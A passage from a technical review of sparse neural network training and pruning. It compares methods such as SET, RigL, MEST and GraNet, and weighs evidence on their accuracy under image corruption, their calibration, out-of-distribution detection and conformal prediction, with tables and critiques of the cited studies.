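1. Set the number of connections to replace, $k$. It is a share of the active connections that shrinks along a cosine curve:

$$k = \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\text{end}}}\right)(1-s)\,N.$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T_{\text{end}}$ is the step at which updates stop, $s$ is the layer's sparsity, and $N$ is its number of possible connections. With $\alpha = 0.3$, $k$ is 2,212 at the start and 1,106 halfway to $T_{\text{end}}$.

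2. Remove the $k$ active connections with the smallest magnitudes.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every possible connection in the layer, including the absent ones. An absent connection has a weight of zero, but its gradient still gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved away from zero.
4. Activate the $k$ inactive connections with the largest gradients and start them at zero. The connections removed in step 2 are eligible too.
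5. Train with the new mask until the next update.

If a new connection has a gradient of −0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, plain gradient descent moves its weight from 0 to 0.09 in the first step. The connection will probably be removed at the next mask update unless it has outgrown the smallest established weights by then. The ImageNet settings of Evci and colleagues allow about 250 mask updates, which replace 15% of the active connections on average. Counting repeats, the total replaced is about 37 times the number of active connections. At 80% sparsity, there are only five times as many possible connections as active ones, so the search can try a large part of the layer.

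### How SET, RigL, MEST and GraNet differ

| Method | Connections removed | Connections regrown | Weight budget during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET | Smallest magnitude | Random | Constant |
| RigL | Smallest magnitude | Largest gradient | Constant |
| MEST | Smallest combined magnitude and gradient | Random | Slightly above the target, shrinking to it |
| GraNet | Smallest magnitude | Largest gradient, but fewer than removed | Well above the target, falling to it |

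SET is the oldest of the four. In *Scalable Training of Artificial Neural Networks with Adaptive Sparse Connectivity*, Mocanu, Mocanu and colleagues (2017) used it to replace 30% of the connections after every epoch. SET regrows connections at random, so it needs no information about absent ones. RigL needs the gradients of absent connections, and Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2021) object in *MEST* that this requires as much memory as dense training. Evci and colleagues partly answer this objection in the RigL paper by noting that a program can work through the layers one at a time and keep only the largest gradients.

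MEST, designed for training on phones and similar devices, ranks a weight $w$ by

$$|w| + \lambda\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\right|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the gradient. A small weight that is changing fast can therefore survive. In the version with a soft memory limit, MEST adds connections first, trains them alongside the old ones, and only then removes the least important. Yuan and colleagues compare this to an "undo" function, because a new connection that turns out to be useless doesn't cost the network an old one.

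GraNet combines regrowth with gradual pruning. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) describes two versions, one starting from a dense network and the other at 50% sparsity. Wu and colleagues started GraNet at 20% sparsity on the small datasets and raised the sparsity over the first half of training, on the same cubic curve as Zhu and Gupta's gradual pruning. For a final sparsity of 40%, GraNet starts with 80% of the weights, has 62.5% a quarter of the way through training and reaches 60% at the midpoint. MEST starts with 66% and approaches 60% slowly, while SET and RigL have 60% throughout.

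To make the four methods easier to compare, Wu and colleagues removed weights by magnitude in all of them and tried both random and gradient-based regrowth with each budget. Their version of MEST therefore keeps the original's soft budget but not its way of ranking weights.

### Moving and fixed masks on clean images

The clearest test of a moving mask is a fixed one with the same sparsity and layerwise ratios. Evci and colleagues ran this test with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where the dense network reached 76.8%:

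| Clean accuracy | 80% sparse | 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed random mask, uniform ratios | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| SET, uniform ratios | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL, uniform ratios | 74.6% | 72.0% |
| Fixed random mask, ERK ratios | 72.1% | 67.7% |
| RigL, ERK ratios | 75.1% | 73.0% |

Over half of RigL's advantage with uniform ratios also appears with SET, which chooses new connections at random. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from replacing weak connections at all, and that using gradients to choose the new ones adds to it. The gain is larger at 90% sparsity than at 80%, which would make sense if sparser random masks are more likely to lack connections the network needs. Training with RigL for five times as many steps raised accuracy to 76.6% at 80% sparsity, close to that of the dense network trained for the original number of steps.

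On small images, the advantage of a changing mask is less clear. *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow* calls GraSP's fixed masks "quite competitive" with dynamic methods. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-32, Yuan and colleagues report that MEST beat GraSP by 1.54 points and SET by 1.14, so SET was only 0.4 points ahead of GraSP. In *FGGP* (2024), a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 at 98% sparsity reached 89.2% with SET, 92.0% with RigL and 93.4% with GraNet. Su and colleagues got 92.45% at that sparsity from a fixed random mask with carefully chosen layerwise ratios. The training recipes differ, so these results don't rank the methods, but a fixed mask can evidently come close to a changing one.

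The choice between random and gradient-based regrowth may matter less in some networks. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) compares SET with RigL on a vision transformer at five sparsities from 60% to 95%. The p-values ranged from 0.036 to 0.056, so the evidence for a difference was borderline at every sparsity.

### Corrupted images at low sparsity

In an initial experiment with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, Wu and colleagues found that SET at 50% sparsity beat dense training on 18 of 19 corruptions. This led them to propose the "Dynamic Sparsity Corruption Robustness" hypothesis that dynamic sparse training at low sparsity improves robustness to image corruption compared with dense training.

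Their tests cover several architectures and kinds of data. ImageNet-C̄ adds ten corruptions chosen to differ from those in ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-3DCC takes account of the depth of a scene when it adds fog, camera motion and similar effects. UCF101 consists of video clips of human actions, which they corrupted in 16 ways. DeiT is a vision transformer, and I3D and 3D ResNet-50 are video classifiers. The summary table uses gradient-based regrowth for all three methods:

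| Test data | Network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG-16 | 40% | 73.32% | 73.64% | 73.47% | 73.32% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65% | 52.56% | 52.56% | 51.78% |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42% | 16.46% | 16.50% | 15.82% |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38% | 38.70% | 38.64% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet-C̄ | ResNet-50 | 10% | 40.38% | 41.44% | 40.50% | 41.07% |
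| ImageNet-3DCC | ResNet-50 | 10% | 43.62% | 44.08% | 43.87% | 44.46% |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base | 10% | 54.68% | 54.73% | 55.15% | 54.94% |
| Corrupted UCF101 | 3D ResNet-50 | 10% | 51.14% | 52.71% | 53.00% | 53.57% |
| Corrupted UCF101 | I3D | 10% | 53.58% | 55.00% | 56.30% | 55.21% |

The sparse networks won 26 of the 27 comparisons and tied one, GraNet on CIFAR-10-C. Wu and colleagues nevertheless count that row as a win for all three methods. In the 21 comparisons on still images, the median gain was 0.34 points and only three gains exceeded one point. The gains on video were larger, from 1.4 to 2.7 points.

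The 26 wins out of 27 are weaker evidence than they would be if the comparisons were independent. Each row compares three methods with the same dense result, and three rows appear to test the same ResNet-50 networks. If the dense ResNet-50 came from an unlucky run, all nine comparisons in those rows would favor sparsity. Wu and colleagues trained each network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet three times, but the table does not report the spread between runs. They do not mention repeating the ImageNet or video experiments, so a difference of 0.3 points on ImageNet-C could be chance.

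The choice of sparsity may also have helped the sparse networks. On the three small datasets they tried sparsities from 30% to 70%, but the table shows only 40%, which they single out as a level where the methods did well on CIFAR-10-C. If they picked it after seeing the results on corrupted images, the sparse networks had several chances to score well and the dense reference had only one.

Longer training confounds the results for iterative pruning, but it is unlikely to explain the results here, because the paper lists a single number of epochs for each network and dataset.

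The table also leaves out clean accuracy, without which readers can't calculate an excess gain or loss. Equal clean accuracy does not guarantee equal corruption accuracy. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, found lottery tickets that matched dense networks on clean images but did worse on corrupted ones in several settings. Wu and colleagues do report both clean and corrupted results for image segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. SET at 10% sparsity raised the share of correctly labelled pixels by 0.01 points on clean images and 0.59 on corrupted ones. But mean intersection over union, which measures how well predicted and true regions overlap, rose by 0.76 points on clean images and 0.49 on corrupted ones, so only the first measure shows an excess gain. These networks also started from a pruned, pretrained model instead of a random sparse one.

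### Noise, new domains and higher sparsity

The gains were concentrated in noise, where Hooker's gradually pruned networks had their largest losses. At the highest severity of Gaussian and impulse noise, MEST's accuracy on ImageNet-C was nearly 25% higher than the dense network's in relative terms, but its average accuracy over all corruptions and severities was only 0.26 points higher. A gain of two points on the three noise corruptions alone would raise the average by 0.4 points, so the network probably gained little or lost slightly on many of the others. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains on noise to less reliance on fine image detail, which they examined by filtering image frequencies.

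Augmentation seems to supply much of the same benefit. Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels, raised the dense network's score on corrupted CIFAR-100 images by three points and cut SET's lead over dense training from 0.92 points to 0.18. Wu and colleagues call the two techniques complementary because the combination scored highest, although SET added little to what Mixup achieved alone.

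The appendix also reports tests of the ImageNet networks on new kinds of images. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, RigL scored 40.04%, compared with 37.84% for the dense network. This 2.2-point gain is the largest on still images apart from the Fashion-MNIST results below. MEST and GraNet gained about half a point. On the re-collected photographs of ImageNetV2, the average changes ranged from −0.15 to +0.34 points, and all three methods fell slightly below the dense network on the subset built to resemble the original test images most closely. Dynamic training thus shows no consistent benefit on ordinary new photographs.

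Evidence at high sparsity comes from a small, fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes:

| Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST-C | 95% sparse | 97% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| SET | 25.55 ± 0.32% | 23.44 ± 1.79% |
| RigL | 25.03 ± 1.11% | 25.23 ± 1.39% |

The dense network scored 19.82 ± 0.32%, so these gains of four to six points are much larger than the variation between runs. CHTs, a newer method that chooses new connections using ideas from network science, reached 27.38% at 95% sparsity. But guessing gives 10%, so a dense network at 20% is a weak baseline. Fully connected networks also process images very differently from convolutional ones, and the tests on convolutional networks stopped at 70% sparsity.

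At the sparsities in the summary table, the practical savings are small. RigL at 10% sparsity needs 5% less arithmetic to train a ResNet-50, and at 40% it needs 40% less for a ResNet-34. Both figures assume hardware that can skip zeros, but Wu and colleagues simulated sparsity by masking dense computations. When Yuan and colleagues timed a convolutional layer on a Samsung Galaxy S20 phone, removing individual weights gave no speedup below 80% sparsity and could slow training.

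### Movement of the mask or sparsity itself?

The studies that compared a changing mask with a fixed one measured clean accuracy, mostly at high sparsity. Wu and colleagues measured corruption accuracy, mostly at low sparsity, but without a fixed mask for comparison. Together, these results don't show that changing the mask protects against corruption, because a fixed mask does less harm at low sparsity and changing it has less room to help. Liu's large networks matched dense accuracy with fixed random masks at 60% to 70% sparsity on CIFAR-10, so a fixed mask that removes 10% or 40% of the weights might give the same small gains under corruption.

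Wu and colleagues explain their results as implicit regularization, a side effect of training that discourages reliance on unimportant features. Liu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for fixed random masks. An early experiment by Mocanu and colleagues gives a hint that the mask doesn't need to move for this effect. They trained restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of network that models data without labels. Dense networks overfitted, while sparse ones resisted overfitting whether the mask moved or stayed fixed, though SET, which moves the mask, reached better results.

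At 10% sparsity, regrowth may reset many weak weights to zero as well as search for better connections. In the ResNet-50 experiments, each update initially removes a tenth of the active weights, or 9% of all the weights in the network, and only 10% were absent beforehand. If the removed connections can return, as in RigL, regrowth restores nearly half of the available candidates, so many of the weak weights just removed may return at zero. Separating the effect of these resets from that of changing connections would need another control besides the fixed mask: a dense network whose smallest weights are reset to zero on the same schedule.

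## Do confidence scores and detection of foreign inputs suffer too?

Most of the comparisons so far count correct answers. Many systems also rely on a network's confidence, for example to decide which cases to pass to a person, and pruning can change confidence without changing the answers. Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, shows that calibration can change separately from accuracy. It divides a network's raw class scores by a constant chosen on held-out data, which can reduce calibration error considerably but doesn't change the top class or, therefore, accuracy. With only two classes, the ranking of inputs by confidence also stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change.

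The measures also diverge as networks get sparser. In *Embracing Unknown Step by Step*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SET, the dynamic method that regrows connections at random. They tested it on two groups of foreign images. The "near" group (CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet) resembles CIFAR-10, and the "far" group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

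| Sparsity | Accuracy | Calibration error, points | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94.0% | 3.1 | 0.881 | 0.899 |
| 90% | 93.9% | 3.2 | 0.885 | 0.902 |
| 95% | 92.6% | 3.5 | 0.873 | 0.897 |
| 99% | 87.6% | 2.5 | 0.821 | 0.851 |

Between 95% and 99% sparsity, accuracy and detection both got about five points worse, but calibration error fell by a point. The sparsest network made more mistakes, and its confidence scores were also lower. It would rank as the most reliable of the four networks if judged by calibration error alone.

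### Calibration after ordinary pruning

At moderate sparsity, ordinary pruning seems to do little harm to calibration. In *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein applied three pruning methods to networks trained on CIFAR-10. They raised the pruning ratio from 0 to 70% in steps of ten points, fine-tuned each pruned network for 40 epochs, and ran every experiment three times. Network slimming, the third method in the table, adds a penalty during dense training that pushes the scaling factors of unneeded channels toward zero, then removes those channels.

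| What the method removes | Networks | Calibration error on clean images, compared with dense | Accuracy on corrupted images, compared with dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual weights of smallest magnitude | VGG-19, ResNet-110 | Lower at every ratio | Similar or better |
| Filters with the smallest weights | VGG-16, ResNet-110 | Similar or lower up to 50%, then slightly higher | Similar or better |
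| Channels with the smallest scaling factors | VGG-19, ResNet-164 | Similar or lower up to 40% (VGG-19) or 50% (ResNet-164), then slightly higher | Similar for VGG-19; worse for ResNet-164 from about 60% |

On corrupted images, the pruned networks' calibration error was similar to the dense networks' or lower at all five severities. But the dense networks were themselves poorly calibrated on these images. As severity rose, accuracy fell from over 90% to below 55%, and calibration error grew to more than five times its value on clean images.

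The pruning ratios are not comparable across the table. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues removed filters only from the first layer of each block in the first stage. That stage holds about 5% of the weights, so a 70% ratio removes about 3% of the whole network. In VGG-16 they pruned the large late layers, where the same ratio would remove nearly 80% of the convolutional weights. The good result for filter pruning on ResNet-110 is therefore weak evidence that the method works well under heavy compression.

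The results for pruning individual weights are more informative, and they agree with Diffenderfer's finding that a ResNet-18 lost almost nothing on corrupted images after one-shot pruning to 80%. The extra 40 epochs of training may explain part of the improvement in calibration, since calibration improved even at a pruning ratio of 10%, where pruning should change little. Retraining a dense network for the same 40 epochs would show how large that part is. The paper's results mostly support its weaker conclusion, that pruning did no harm, rather than the claim in its abstract that pruning substantially improves robustness to corruption.

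### Calibrating the network before pruning it

Venkatesh, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrate and Prune*, tried to improve calibration earlier, while training the dense network. They suspected that the largest weights, which magnitude pruning keeps, are also the most likely to make a network overconfident. If so, making the dense network less overconfident should lead to better lottery tickets. They pruned iteratively in the usual steps of 20%, rewinding the weights to their values at the end of the first epoch.

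They compared five additions to dense training. One was Mixup. Another pulls uncertain predictions toward a uniform distribution $U$ over the classes:

$$L = \sum_i \left[ L_{\text{CE}}^{(i)} + \lambda\,\beta_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i) \right].$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, $p_i$ is the network's average prediction over several passes with randomly disabled units, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far that prediction is from uniform. The weight $\beta_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and one minus the confidence if it is right. For a correct answer at 95% confidence, $\beta_i$ is 0.05, so the loss pulls the prediction toward uniform a twentieth as strongly as it would if the answer were wrong.

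A third addition penalises uneven numbers of predictions across the confidence bins. This aim is questionable, because a network that is right 95% of the time should be confident about most inputs. If it spread its predictions evenly over all the bins, it would be badly underconfident. The penalty can help only by mildly reducing overconfidence.

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a small fully connected network, the additions made almost no difference. Venkatesh and colleagues think such simple networks were probably well calibrated already. They report clearer gains in accuracy and calibration for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also report gains under distribution shift, but in those tests they retrained the tickets on the shifted data. The tests therefore show that a ticket can transfer to a new dataset, but not whether it stays reliable on data it has never seen.

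It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the masks. In Su's tests, masks chosen on scrambled data worked as well as ordinary ones once the weights were reset to their initial values. Shuffling the calibrated masks within each layer would show whether it matters which weights are kept within a layer.

### Calibration in networks trained sparsely

Lei, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *Calibrating the Rigged Lottery* that RigL, which trains networks that are sparse from the start, made overconfidence worse. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, calibration error rose with sparsity and was worst at about 95%, the highest sparsity that kept accuracy close to the dense network's. Beyond that, accuracy dropped sharply, while calibration error fell and then rose again. They explain the fall in calibration error by comparing the very sparse network to a shallow one, which can learn some patterns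 but cannot fit all the data.

Their remedy, CigL, adds a second mask to RigL's. RigL's mask $M$ decides which connections exist. In every training step a random mask $Z$ also switches off a small share of the active weights, about 10%, for that step only. In a network at 95% sparsity, about 4.5% of the weights are then active instead of 5%. Near the end of training, RigL's mask stops changing, and CigL saves one masked copy of the weights per epoch and averages the copies:

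$$W_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M \odot Z_i \odot W_i.$$

The result is a single network of the intended sparsity, so it takes no more computation to run than RigL's. Lei and colleagues show that this procedure approximates a Bayesian model, which averages over many plausible sets of weights, and they attribute the better calibration to this. When they removed the random mask, accuracy still improved on RigL's but calibration improved less. Removing weight averaging made both accuracy and calibration worse at 95% and 99% sparsity.

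The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10. WRN-22-2 is a much smaller network than ResNet-50. Monte Carlo dropout, one of the alternatives they tried, runs the network several times with different weights switched off and averages the predictions.

| Network and sparsity | Accuracy, RigL | Calibration error in points: RigL | RigL with Monte Carlo dropout | CigL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 80% | 94.0% | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
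| ResNet-50, 90% | 93.8% | 4.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-50, 95% | 93.2% | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50, 99% | 91.3% | 5.7 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| WRN-22-2, 80% | 93.1% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| WRN-22-2, 90% | 92.3% | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| WRN-22-2, 95% | 91.0% | 2.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| WRN-22-2, 99% | 83.8% | 1.5 | 15.0 | 1.0 |

CigL improved calibration in all eight cases and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The largest reduction in calibration error was 2.7 points, which the paper gives as 47.8%, for ResNet-50 at 99% sparsity. Monte Carlo dropout had a lower calibration error than CigL in five of the eight cases, but it always lowered accuracy and could fail badly at high sparsity.

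The paper's general claim about overconfidence also does not fit all the RigL figures. As sparsity increased, calibration error rose in ResNet-50 but halved in WRN-22-2, where accuracy fell by nine points. Liu found that calibration error grew with network size under fixed random masks, so a small, very sparse network may lack the capacity to become overconfident. The main experiments with CigL used ordinary test images, and good calibration on those does not guarantee good calibration under distribution shift.

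### Detecting foreign images after sparse training

In their 2024 paper, Lei and colleagues turned to foreign inputs and concluded that sparse training makes detection worse. In their opening comparison, RigL and SET have a lower AUROC than dense training on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, the appendix also gives scores for a dense network, taken from the OpenOOD benchmark, and these lead to a different conclusion:

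| Training | AUROC, near | AUROC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.869 | 0.896 |
| RigL, 80% sparse | 0.882 | 0.909 |
| RigL, 90% sparse | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| RigL, 95% sparse | 0.867 | 0.882 |
| RigL, 99% sparse | 0.818 | 0.845 |

In these figures, the pruned networks detected foreign inputs slightly better than the dense ones at 80% and 90% sparsity, and clearly worse only at 99%. The dense scores come from another study, so gaps of a point or two may reflect different training runs. Still, the table is consistent with Liu's finding that large networks with random masks could detect foreign inputs as well as dense networks at 80% sparsity.

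An AUROC near 0.9 can make detection seem better than it is. The paper also reports the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, usually read as the share of foreign images that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. For CIFAR-100 images, this rate was 62% with the dense network. With SET, it was 64% at 80% sparsity and 75% at 99%, so the detector accepted most of these foreign images with or without pruning.

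To improve detection, Lei and colleagues developed MOON, which makes three changes to sparse training. The first gives the network an extra output for "unknown", with probability $p_{K+1}$ when there are $K$ real classes, and changes the loss for images that the network gets wrong to

$$-\left(1 + \frac{w}{1 + w\,p_{K+1}}\right)\log p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. For images it gets right, the loss is the usual $-\log p_y$. Suppose $w = 1$ and the network gives 20% to the correct class, 70% to a wrong one and 10% to "unknown". The loss is 3.07. If it moves 40 points from the wrong class to "unknown", the loss falls to 2.68, although the correct class has gained nothing. The network thus learns to express doubt about hard images, and it needs no foreign images for this.

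The second change is a schedule for the weight $w$, which is zero in the first few epochs, when the network still gets easy images wrong, and then rises steadily. The third change is to average the network's weights over the last fifth of training.

With RigL, MOON raised average AUROC by 1.2 to 3.4 points, depending on sparsity and the group of foreign images. The "up to 8.4%" in the abstract is a relative gain, from 0.861 to 0.934 on SVHN at 95% sparsity. With SET, MOON cut calibration error from 2.5–3.5 points to 0.8–2.0 points, and accuracy rose by about a point or less.

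These gains seem to depend heavily on tuning. At 95% sparsity, AUROC on the near group was 0.887 when $w$ ended at 1, 0.844 at 0.1, and 0.865 at 0.001, compared with 0.867 for plain RigL. The lack of a smooth trend suggests that training runs vary more than the small standard deviations imply. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't show that the gains are reliable either, because it assumes that the extra output learns to store what is unknown and that foreign images resemble hard familiar ones inside the network. The second assumption is plausible for CIFAR-100 but less so for house numbers or textures.

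### Pruning in order to detect

Removing weights can also help detection directly. *On the Effectiveness of Sparsification for Detecting the Deep Unknowns* (Sun and Li, 2021) introduced DICE, which prunes a trained network's last layer. That layer computes the score of class $c$ as a sum over units, $\sum_i w_{ic} h_i(x)$, where $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$. DICE estimates each connection's average contribution over the training images, $w_{ic}\,\mathbb{E}[h_i(x)]$, and keeps only the connections with the largest contributions. It then computes its detection score from the sparser layer.

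An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose a class score is the sum of 100 contributions. On familiar images, ten of them average 1.0 and the other ninety average 0.01, so the total averages 10.9. On foreign images, all 100 average zero. If each contribution varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the total has a standard deviation of 2.0, and the familiar and foreign averages are about 5.5 standard deviations apart. Keeping only the ten large contributions lowers the familiar average slightly, to 10, but reduces the standard deviation to 0.63, so the averages are nearly 16 standard deviations apart.

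DICE's benefit is compatible with the idea that pruned networks handle noise badly because they have fewer signals to average. The effect of removing connections depends on how informative they are. DICE helps when many connections add variation but little information. If all 100 contributions were equally informative, removing 90 of them would reduce the separation between familiar and foreign images.

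In *Average of Pruning* (2023), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues address a different problem. Detection can get worse late in training and vary between epochs even when accuracy is steady. They prune the network to limit overfitting and average its weights over training to smooth out the variation. MOON and CigL also average weights near the end of training, so averaging may account for some of the benefits of all three methods.

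DICE and Average of Pruning remove weights to improve the detection score. DICE prunes only the last layer, so it saves little memory, and a system can still use the full layer to classify images. The success of these two methods doesn't show that pruning a network to save memory will help it detect foreign inputs, since ordinary pruning isn't designed to improve detection.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

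Conformal prediction takes another approach to uncertainty. Instead of one label with a confidence, it gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026), in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning*, apply it to pruned language models that sort texts into fixed classes. The procedure is:

1. Prune the model and freeze it. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in pruning or in choosing settings.
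2. For each of these examples, compute the score $s(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$ of the correct label. A high score means that the model found the correct label unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k = \lceil 0.9\,(n+1) \rceil$. With 1,024 examples, this is the 923rd.
4. For a new text, include every label whose score is at or below the threshold. A threshold of 2.3, for instance, admits every label with a probability of at least 10%.

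The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 1,024 examples and the new one is equally likely. If no scores are tied, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,025 ranks, so it falls within the first 923 with probability 923/1,025, or 90.05%.

Nothing in this argument depends on how the model was pruned. Even a randomly pruned model gets 90% coverage, but a poor model needs larger sets to reach it. Shihab and colleagues therefore designed their pruning rule to keep the sets small. They give each weight $w_j$ of the trained model the importance

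$$I(w_j) = w_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial w_j}\right)^{2}\right],$$

which is the average square of the weight-times-gradient product that SNIP uses. They blend this with the ranking of an existing method, such as Wanda, which multiplies a weight's magnitude by the strength of its input signals, or SparseGPT, which tries to preserve each layer's output. They also prove that if pruning changes every score by less than $\varepsilon$, only labels within $2\varepsilon$ above the old threshold can newly enter a set: the label's own score can fall by $\varepsilon$ and the threshold can rise by $\varepsilon$.

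The table shows their results at 50% sparsity on DBpedia-14, a dataset with 14 classes.

| Model and pruning method | Accuracy | Coverage | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, dense | 96.3% | 90.2% | 1.43 |
| RoBERTa-base, magnitude | 93.4% | 90.0% | 2.31 |
| RoBERTa-base, magnitude with the new rule | 94.6% | 90.1% | 1.88 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SparseGPT | 34.7% | 90.1% | 10.1 |
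| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SparseGPT with the new rule | 36.6% | 90.2% | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wanda | 31.0% | 90.1% | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Wanda with the new rule | 29.5% | 90.2% | 9.0 |

Coverage is the same throughout, but magnitude pruning made RoBERTa's prediction sets 60% larger. The new rule reversed about half of that increase. Qwen's sets are hardly useful with or without the rule. If all classes were equally common, random sets averaging 12.6 labels would also reach 90% coverage.

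Much of the gain seems to come simply from using labelled gradients. In a separate comparison, Wanda combined with a SNIP-style score gave sets averaging 9.2 labels at 35.2% accuracy, while the new rule gave sets averaging 9.0 labels at 29.7%. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not establish a difference in set size between the two methods. A more demanding version of the rule, which concentrates on labels with scores near the threshold, reduced the average to 8.4 labels with Wanda and 7.8 with SparseGPT.

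Kim cites *A Unified Benchmark for Quantized and Sparse LLMs via Conformal Prediction*, which also uses this approach for compressed models. Recalibrating each model separately brings all of them close to the target coverage, so the useful result in any such comparison is the size of the prediction sets.

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. If the new texts are harder than the calibration examples, their correct labels tend to have higher scores, and fewer than 90% may fall below the old threshold. The coverage figures above come from test data of the same kind as the calibration data, so they don't show how far coverage would drop under a shift, or whether it would drop further for a pruned model than for a dense one. Recalibrating on labelled examples from the new distribution restores the guarantee, but someone has to notice the shift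 and label the data. Even without a shift, the 90% is an average over all inputs. Hooker found that pruning hurts some classes much more than others, so coverage for those classes could be well below 90% even if overall coverage stays at 90%.

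## What do comparisons under one protocol show?

Most of the conflicting results so far come from studies that differ in networks, training time and corruptions as well as in pruning method. A fairer test trains every kind of pruned network under one protocol and compares them with the same dense references. Kim does this for one-shot pruning, iterative pruning, lottery tickets, SNIP and random masks in a preprint from July 2026. Kim asks whether a pruned network that has regained the dense network's accuracy can replace it in a running system without any other changes.

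### Ten networks at 80% sparsity

The largest comparison uses ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The dense references have 11.17 million weights and train for 200 epochs. The pruning recipes differ mainly in how much they keep from the trained dense network:

- One-shot pruning uses a global magnitude ranking and fine-tunes the surviving weights for 30 epochs.
- The lottery ticket uses a mask chosen in the same way, but resets the surviving weights to their original random values and trains them for 200 epochs. A variant starts the same mask from new random values.
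- Iterative pruning takes only two rounds, with 20 epochs of fine-tuning in each. With equal steps, each round has to remove 55% of the remaining weights. The resulting subnetwork then apparently trains for 200 epochs, like the ticket.
- SNIP chooses its mask before training.
- One random mask spreads its zeros evenly over the whole network. Another copies the ticket's layerwise ratios and randomizes only the positions.
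- A staged recipe prunes the trained network in four steps.

The small dense network is a plain convolutional classifier that shows what a low-capacity model can do. Corruption accuracy covers all 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C at three of the five severity levels. The last column gives the excess drop, calculated from Kim's figures.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Corruption accuracy | AUROC | Excess drop, points |
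|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reference | 94.53% | 72.42% | 0.8609 | – |
| One-shot | 94.23% | 71.86% | 0.8596 | 0.3 |
| Iterative | 94.25% | 71.40% | 0.8520 | 0.7 |
| Lottery ticket | 94.39% | 71.27% | 0.8427 | 1.0 |
| Ticket's mask, new random weights | 94.33% | 71.18% | 0.8490 | 1.0 |
| SNIP | 94.31% | 70.84% | 0.8554 | 1.4 |
| Random mask, ticket's layerwise ratios | 94.34% | 70.79% | 0.8487 | 1.4 |
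| Random mask, global | 93.70% | 70.58% | 0.8324 | 1.0 |
| Staged | 91.48% | 67.28% | 0.8494 | 2.1 |
| Small dense network | 88.10% | 61.01% | 0.7983 | 5.0 |

Seven of the eight pruned networks came within one percentage point of the dense network's accuracy on clean images, but all seven lost proportionally more accuracy on corrupted images. One-shot pruning did best and random masks did worst. The global random mask had a smaller excess drop than the layerwise random mask only because it lost more accuracy on clean images.

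The one-for-one subtraction is questionable here because a one-point difference in clean accuracy between the dense reference and the small dense network corresponds to a difference of about 1.8 points under corruption. If the same ratio held for pruned networks, the excess drop would disappear for one-shot pruning and the staged recipe, and shrink to 0.4 points for the global random mask. SNIP and the layerwise random mask would still have an excess drop of more than a point. The ratio is a rough guide because it comes from two networks of different design, but it shows how much the smallest and largest deficits in the table depend on the method of adjustment.

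Four of the recipes differ by one component at a time. One-shot pruning keeps the learned mask and the trained weights, the ticket keeps the mask and the initial weights, its variant keeps only the mask, and the layerwise random mask keeps only the ratios. Corruption accuracy falls in that order, from 71.86% to 71.27%, 71.18% and 70.79%, while clean accuracy varies by less than 0.2 points. This might mean that learned positions and values help on corrupted images even when they make no difference on clean ones. Su's tests on clean images could not have detected such an effect. However, the pattern is absent at 50% sparsity, where the same recipes scored 71.73%, 71.85%, 71.83% and 72.13%, and the dense reference scored 71.75%.

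### How stable is the ranking?

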